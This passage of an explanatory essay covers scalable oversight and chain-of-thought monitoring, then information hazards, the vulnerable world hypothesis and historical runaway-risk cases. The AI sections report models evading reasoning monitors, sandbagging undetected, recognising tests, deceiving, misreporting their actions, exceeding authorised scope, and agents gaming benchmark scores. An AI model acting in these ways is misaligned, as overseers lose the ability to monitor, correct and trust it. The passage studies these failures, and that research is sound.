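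An overseer does not have to supervise a much stronger system directly. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, four steps with a 90% chance each have a 66% chance of all succeeding. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and the resulting chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general rating:

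| Game | What the Guard must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through conversation | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% win rate in debates is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The Wargames figure is close to the 9% from the Elo formula only by coincidence, because the 400-point gap here is in general rating, not in the rating for that game. The overseer's chances fall further as the gap grows. Nesting helps most when an overseer would usually beat an equally able Houdini. If the Houdini would usually win, extra steps mostly add games that the overseer is likely to lose.

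These figures do not measure how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the escapes took place in a story rather than on a real computer. The calculation also assumes that the trends continue at higher ability levels and that the steps are independent. Real overseers could make several checks and limit what a system can access.

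The figures are also for a single attempt at nested oversight, while real overseers would have to succeed repeatedly. If they had a 1% chance each month of permanently losing control, their chance of still being in control would fall to 50% after about 69 months.

### When checking is easier than finding

Elo games put the two sides in direct competition, but an overseer often has an easier job than the system it checks. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes many attempts, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

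Checking is harder when the claim is that something does not exist. To show that a program has no faults, a reviewer must rule out every way it could go wrong, while a saboteur needs to hide only one fault. Some results also can't be tested quickly. If a system predicts that a drug will be safe for 30 years, even the most skilled doctors would have to wait 30 years to observe the full period.

A good check can also become less reliable when a system makes many attempts to pass it. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about ten of every thousand bad answers will pass. If developers reward the system for answers that pass, it may learn to produce more answers like those ten.

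Wen and colleagues expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes evaluating a system's output from evaluating the process that produced it. People who cannot judge a plan by reading it may still learn something from how the system arrived at it.

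### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended adding such monitoring to other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that later changes to models might make it less useful.

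The method works best if a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem and has little control over what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported in March 2026 that leading models had very little of this control. Six months later this was no longer true of the company's best model. According to Forkast, a measure of control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

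OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in innocent-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

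OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model might also receive fewer flags because it is harder to monitor. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitors catch the first 80 times and the second 40 times. The second would get half as many flags despite behaving no better. Astra's improvement may still be real, because monitors can also check a model's actions, and Astra did better on other alignment tests too.

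A model that recognises one of those tests may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

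Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models which predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give it more control over what it does write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

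Reading more of a model's reasoning does not always help a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning as well as the actions. In other tests, the reasoning helped. A monitor might accept a plausible explanation and overlook an action it would otherwise have questioned.

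Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. The training does not use a monitor's verdict as a reward, a practice that might teach a model to hide its intentions. But these were test models, so the result is only weak evidence about the most capable systems.

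### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Internal tests can stop a company from releasing a model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but more likely to exceed its authorised scope, as other AI agents had done earlier in 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

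The cancellation is good evidence that tests can catch some failures and that a company will sometimes act on them, but it does not show how many failures the tests miss. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's findings that the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading as models improve, an unchanged score means that safety is getting worse.

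### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also help people correct other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, one at a time, including deception, unsupported claims, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and checked the scores.

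The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how far the method had closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ results. If a method closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 43% but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's ability at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

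The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' figures was the best of about 150 noisy results.

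In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data over about 60 hours to correct a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but the two models had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 156 and 158, so the result is little evidence that people could correct a system far more able than themselves.

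Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best did not involve cheating. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might have cheated without being caught.

The first version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate, because the agents can work only on failures that people already know how to measure. A benchmark for deception, for instance, counts only lies that its makers can recognise. No such benchmark exists for eliciting a system's latent knowledge. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

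They also worry that alignment research may progress more slowly than capabilities research, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. With 30-minute trials, one chip can test 48 methods a day. If each trial took three days, the same chip would need 144 days to test 48.

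## Discoveries that are dangerous in anyone's hands

Good oversight can show that an AI system is doing what people asked, but not that the answer is safe to know. The system that found the rule about viral shells had no fault for an overseer to catch. The danger of such a result depends on how far it spreads, what people can do with it, and how quickly others can protect themselves.

### Information hazards, dual use and recipes for ruin

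Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes but is still broad enough to cover both the blueprint of a nuclear weapon and the ending of a film, which can spoil the film for someone who has not seen it.

Specific details, such as the blueprint, are a data hazard. A general idea can also be hazardous (an idea hazard) if a skilled person could work out the details alone. After the United States exploded atomic bombs in 1945, for example, every other government knew that such a bomb was possible. The gene therapy company would create an idea hazard if it kept its formula secret but announced that a general rule existed.

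Information that is already public can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it. A person who wants to do harm has many possible methods, and a debate about the most worrying one can help them find it sooner. Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

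Dual use differs from an information hazard because it concerns what people can do with something, not how it spreads. A tractor is dual-use because it can pull a plough or a cannon, but selling one reveals no secret. The ending of a film is an information hazard but has no military use. The rule about viral shells is both dual-use and an information hazard.

A recipe for ruin is far more dangerous than most things in either category. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes it as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of people. An earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), requires only that it do catastrophic damage, but specifies that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow the recipe. Nuclear weapons meet neither definition,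 because they need materials that are very hard to produce. The rule about viral shells would not qualify if using it for harm took years of training and a well-equipped laboratory. Nobody currently knows of a recipe for ruin.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. They have not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

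He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15% is roughly 1.2 billion, though even that many deaths would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

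The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of people strongly oppose it.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when national security is at stake.
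3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not doomed, because it might leave the default condition in time. He describes four types of vulnerability:

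| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives can cause it | Nuclear weapons that anyone could make from everyday materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
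| 2b | A great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15°C or 20°C |

His main example of Type 1 begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded many other physicists to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists in other countries would also have made the discovery themselves.

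How much destruction followed would depend on how many people could make the bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. If 1,000 people had the ability, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any of them would use it, but if 100 million had it, about 100 would. Together, those attackers could devastate civilisation even if none of them could do so alone.

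A technology that is harder to use can still create a Type 1 vulnerability if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough to cause those deaths.

There is evidence that some people want such a disaster. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with considerable scientific training. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse and then tried to cause one. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but in the 1990s even an organised group with money and scientists did not come close to devastating civilisation.

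The vulnerable world hypothesis is broader than the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, though Nielsen treats them as the same. A recipe for ruin would create an extreme Type 1 vulnerability. The hypothesis could be true even if no such recipe exists, because other vulnerabilities require a powerful state, as in a nuclear first strike, or the emissions of a great many people, as in global warming.

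### Nielsen's argument

Neither a recipe for ruin nor any of the four vulnerabilities requires a superintelligence. Nielsen argues that superintelligence would make them much more dangerous, even if it always obeyed its users. His argument has three premises:

1. A deep understanding of the world gives people power to do both good and harm.
2. Superintelligent AI would greatly speed up discovery, including the discovery of new threats.
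3. Defences against new threats often depend on institutions, which change more slowly than technology.

People who learn to control something for the better can very often use the same knowledge to make it worse. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of AI models that could one day design viruses for medical use. Designers of gene therapies have to learn how to control whether a virus gets past the immune system and whether it has lethal side effects.

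Developers can try to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained its model Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but excluded viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. The model performed extremely poorly on viruses that infect humans. Nielsen doubts that such a safeguard can last. Arc released the model openly, so others can train it further, and companies that develop gene therapies have good medical reasons to want the missing knowledge.

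He acknowledges that learning to control something in both directions is only a rough model of dual use. It does not fit nuclear weapons, for example, because they depend on a chain reaction, which is a new kind of process rather than a useful one reversed. He also considers it an empirical question whether deeper understanding tends to do more good or more harm. The premise is most convincing for broad theories such as quantum mechanics. Narrow results can be much more one-sided. A better treatment for short sight, for example, has few obvious uses as a weapon.

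The claim that AI would speed up discovery rests partly on how slowly people work. Nielsen points out that "a very slow-moving species" found every threat known today, and he suggests that a superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. Experiments would still take time, as Kelly argued. Nielsen accepts that new obstacles would replace some of the old ones, but he still expects a great acceleration. The best evidence so far for such an acceleration comes from mathematics. It is weaker evidence about biology because mathematics, unlike biology, does not depend on experiments.

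Fire shows that defence can be slow and expensive. Anyone can start a fire in seconds, but in 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building rules and alarms. People have usually dealt with new technologies by allowing them and then fixing the problems that arise. This worked reasonably well for the ozone layer, which governments agreed to protect in the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen says this approach has worked for thousands of other innovations and expects it to keep working in the short term. But it works only if problems arise slowly enough for institutions to respond.

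Experts may also fail to foresee a threat. Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who became one of the most senior officers in the US armed forces, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

If all three premises are true, people will face new threats faster than they can build defences, unless AI speeds up defence as well. The premises do not show that any of these threats is a recipe for ruin. Nielsen thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would find one, but he admits that people with other kinds of training have very different intuitions. He also explains that a detailed example is hard to provide, because any path to catastrophe that people can already describe does not take superhuman intelligence to discover. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an example that only a superintelligence could find,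 but it is not evidence that a recipe for ruin exists.

### How vulnerable the world is

Nielsen thinks the world's vulnerability is a matter of degree and changes over time, so it is a mistake to ask simply whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

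The same technology can also be more dangerous in one world than in another. A disease that would kill most people in one population might do little harm in another that was already immune. The order of inventions matters too. Long-range nuclear missiles would be less dangerous if many countries acquired them only after someone had invented an effective missile shield. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against, whatever else people had invented. The only protection might be never to develop the science that leads to it.

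### Two illustrative models

Two simple models show how much the conclusion depends on the numbers. All the numbers are invented, so the models illustrate the reasoning and do not estimate the real risk.

One is a version of Bostrom's urn. Suppose that each major discovery has the same chance $p$ of leading to ruin, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ discoveries does so is

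$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each major discovery has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the total chance is 9.5% after 100 discoveries and 63% after 1,000. If people make ten major discoveries a year, they reach 1,000 in a century. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, they reach 1,000 in a decade. The danger per discovery is the same, but people have a tenth of the time to do anything about it.

This model leaves out defence, so the other treats a single dangerous discovery as a race between someone who will misuse it and people who are developing a protection. Suppose that misuse takes 20 years on average and defence takes 2, and that both waiting times are exponential. This means that the chance of the event in the next month is always the same, however long people have already waited. If $m$ is the average time to misuse and $d$ the average time to defence, the chance that misuse comes first is

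$$\frac{d}{m+d}$$

With these numbers the chance is 2/22, or about 9%. AI could change the result in several ways:

| Effect of AI | Average time to misuse | Average time to defence | Chance that misuse comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2 years | 9% |
| Misuse is ten times faster | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |
| Misuse is ten times faster, defence twice as fast | 2 years | 1 year | 33% |
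| Both are ten times faster | 2 years | 0.2 years | 9% |

The result depends only on the ratio between the two times, so in this model faster science adds no danger if defence speeds up in proportion. But the 9% applies to each dangerous discovery. If AI also leads to ten such discoveries instead of one, the chance that misuse comes before defence at least once is 61%.

Exponential waiting times may overstate the defenders' chances, because they allow a small chance that a protection arrives within days. Factories and safety trials take time whatever anyone discovers. If defence always took exactly two years, a tenfold increase in the speed of misuse would raise the chance that misuse comes first from just under 10% to 63%. No defence would ever arrive against a dominant recipe for ruin, so if the chance of misuse stayed the same every year, someone would eventually use it.

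### Whether discoveries are random draws

People do not discover things by putting a hand into an urn, and several objections to the first model follow from this.

If people have made 10,000 major discoveries, and each had a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 0.005%. The risk of each past discovery was therefore probably much lower than 0.1%. This reasoning has limits, because nobody would be alive to record it if a discovery had caused ruin. Future discoveries may also differ from past ones, especially if a superintelligence makes them.

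People may also be unsure how risky each discovery is, in which case the risks are not independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and a 10% chance that one ball in a hundred is black. The chance that the next ball is black is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 draws the chance of ruin is only about 10%, and it can never exceed that, because there is a 90% chance that the urn has no black balls to draw. A small risk per discovery therefore adds up to near certainty only if people are confident that dangerous discoveries exist.

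Earlier discoveries can also make later ones safer. For example, a faster way to produce vaccines would reduce the danger from many diseases nobody has encountered yet. If $p$, the chance of ruin from each discovery, started at 0.1% and halved after every 100 discoveries, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 18%, however many discoveries people made. People can also choose what to work on. Nielsen agrees that the course of invention is not fixed, and points out that almost all possible technologies will never exist.

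But choosing carefully is difficult if useful and dangerous knowledge are closely related. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Choice can also increase the risk, because a group such as Aum Shinrikyo would deliberately look for a black ball, and an obedient AI system might help it search.

### Knowledge as the remedy

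Deutsch, who argued that people can understand anything that any mind can, is also hopeful about danger. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, he holds that insufficient knowledge causes all evils. In his view, when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they did not know enough in time, never because a law of nature forbids progress.

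If he is right, no recipe for ruin is dominant, because people could in principle learn how to defend themselves against anything. Stopping research would also be dangerous, since it would leave people exposed to threats they did not create. A civilisation that gave up science to avoid making a plague could still be destroyed by a natural one, or by an asteroid it had not learned to deflect. Bostrom notes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that providing more information may be the best remedy when the danger comes from having only part of it.

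The weak point is the phrase "in time", because Deutsch's principle implies that a defence is possible, but not that people will find it before someone misuses the discovery. In the race model, the principle means that the average time to find a defence is finite, but misuse can still happen first.

Deutsch and Rees (2015), in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, debated whether knowledge is enough. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. Smallpox shows how politics can lag behind technology. A vaccine existed from 1796, but the World Health Organization could not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. For much of that time, people knew how to protect themselves from smallpox but had not organised to do it everywhere.

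Deutsch could reply that knowing how to organise a worldwide vaccination campaign is also knowledge. That is reasonable, but if every failure counts as a lack of some kind of knowledge, the principle cannot predict which failures will happen. It also gives no reason to expect that knowledge needed for defence will grow as fast as knowledge needed for attack. People who believe in unlimited progress still have good reason to care about the order in which discoveries arrive.

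Bostrom leaves open whether more knowledge makes people safer overall. He suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard. The hazard is that the rule of seeking and reporting the truth may not survive if researchers allow convenient exceptions to it.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Much of the concern about AI and biology is that AI might help untrained people do work that used to require experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could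 also use the leading language models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it.

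The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the full sequence. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The combined estimate is more informative, and it makes a very large effect on typical tasks unlikely for beginners using those models.

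The participants' experience suggests why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

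These results are evidence against the idea that AI had already made dangerous laboratory work easy for anyone by the middle of 2025. They also show that a recipe for ruin would need more than information, because someone has to carry out the steps. In the race model, if AI made misuse 1.4 times as fast and did nothing for defence, the chance that misuse came first would rise only from 9% to 12%. A speed-up of 2.62 times would raise it to 21%. The comparison is loose because a higher success rate in a supervised laboratory is not the same as faster misuse.

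The trial is much weaker evidence about Nielsen's claim that AI will speed up discovery. The participants were carrying out known procedures, not looking for new ones, and a more able system might discover a method so simple that a beginner could follow it. The trial also left out some difficulties of real misuse, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But Hong and colleagues point out that newer models make fewer mistakes, and that better tools or automated laboratories could increase the effect. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They also suggest that the same models might have helped a trained biologist considerably more than they helped the beginners, because experts can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

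## Discoveries whose effects nobody foresees

The beginners in the laboratory trial followed procedures whose dangers biologists already understood. A discovery can also do harm that its discoverers do not foresee, in which case they have no reason to keep it secret or warn anyone.

An effect is unpredicted if people could have worked it out with the knowledge and instruments of their time, but nobody did. It is unpreventable if people predicted it but could not stop it. For example, the gene therapy company might see that its rule could help someone design a deadly virus, but be unable to prevent this by keeping the rule secret because a rival is about to publish it. An effect is unpredictable if nobody at the time could have worked it out.

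The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that his calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. Kelvin could not have found this gap by checking his arithmetic, but a student could have pointed it out a few decades later. Whether something is predictable therefore depends on who is predicting it and when, and a more able mind might foresee effects that people could not.

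### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy from each fusion could heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. The physicist Hans Bethe studied the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed it with the physicist Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the two men concluded they needed more experiments. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

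Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a classified 1946 report. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as X-rays, which pass easily through the surrounding air. Their "safety factor" was the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. If a patch of air gains 10 units of energy a second and loses 16, its safety factor is 1.6 and it cools. If the factor fell below 1, the air would keep heating itself and the reaction could spread.

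Without measurements, the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions about how often nitrogen nuclei would react. They still found that the losses always exceeded the gains, but it worried them that the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their report, in which the safety factor falls to only about 1.6. The factor gets that low at more than 100 billion degrees, while Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million degrees. At a few million degrees, nitrogen nuclei repel each other too strongly to fuse often.

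Physicists confirmed this in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Nitrogen fused even less readily than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, recalled that nobody had told him directly why they were wanted. People had foreseen a possible effect and correctly concluded that it would not happen, but the measurements came years after the explosion.

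The report also left out the reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Weapons tests roughly doubled the concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This reaction could not have ignited the air, so the report's conclusion was still right, but answering one question about an explosion correctly does not reveal all its other effects.

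In a 1959 interview with the writer Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

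One way to judge such a risk is by its expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to six million tons of TNT, but the bomb released 15 megatons.

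About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers thought lithium-7 would be inert, but it also produced tritium, and Nielsen writes that it did this much faster than they expected. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 contributed most of the explosion's energy.

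*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the Castle Bravo explosion trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone. Radioactive powder fell on Rongelap Atoll, where many people thought it was snow and played in it. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* estimates that 665 people in the Marshall Islands received too much radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles from the test site, and one of its 23 crew members died of radiation poisoning.

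Bravo's designers failed to predict this effect because they left an important nuclear reaction out of their model. They understood nuclear reactions in general, and they could have found this one by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory. Bravo shows that experts with the right theory and strong reasons to be careful can still overlook something that might happen.

The Bravo bomb was 2.5 times as powerful as expected because physicists had misjudged how its lithium would behave. An error that large in the 1946 calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the air would have exceeded the smallest safety factor, 1.6. The air still would not have ignited, because real bombs never heated it to the temperature at which the factor was that small. Nielsen is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

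### Strangelets at particle colliders

In 1999 people worried about another runaway reaction. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, was about to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Ordinary nuclei contain particles called up quarks and down quarks. Physicists have speculated that matter with a third kind, strange quarks, might be more stable. If so, a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

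This could happen only if strange matter were stable, negatively charged lumps of it could exist, and the collider could make them. The lumps would also have to survive being slowed down and then grow by absorbing nuclei. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

Two groups of physicists added evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. If such collisions were very dangerous, the Moon would probably be gone. But if they caused a catastrophe on average once in that time, the Moon would still have had a chance of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of surviving. Its survival can therefore rule out a large risk, but not one at or below this level.

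One group of physicists used this method to calculate upper limits on the risk from ten years of RHIC. The limits ranged from about 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. In the first version of their paper, they had described even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew that judgement after Kent criticised it.

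Kent objected that such limits on the risk look small only if one forgets how many people would die. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, cites a limit of 2 in 100,000, which allows about 100,000 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The limit for the group's revised paper should probably be half that, because in 2015 Kent had corrected its most pessimistic limit to about 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. The other group's main limit, 2 in 100 million, still allowed 120. Kent doubts that the government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

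The leader of a panel on collider safety at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe by the world's population, but people make the same calculation about ordinary risks whenever they compare a small chance of a large loss with a certain smaller one. British rules on nuclear waste required operators to keep the chance of killing a handful of people below about one in a million a year. Kent calculates that an equally strict rule about killing everyone would require a risk well below one in a million billion a year.

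Kent accepts that the collider's benefits might justify a risk but says they cannot make it negligible. He also rejects the argument that the risk is acceptable because asteroids already threaten humanity with a greater one. He says an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one, just as a factory could not excuse killing people by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

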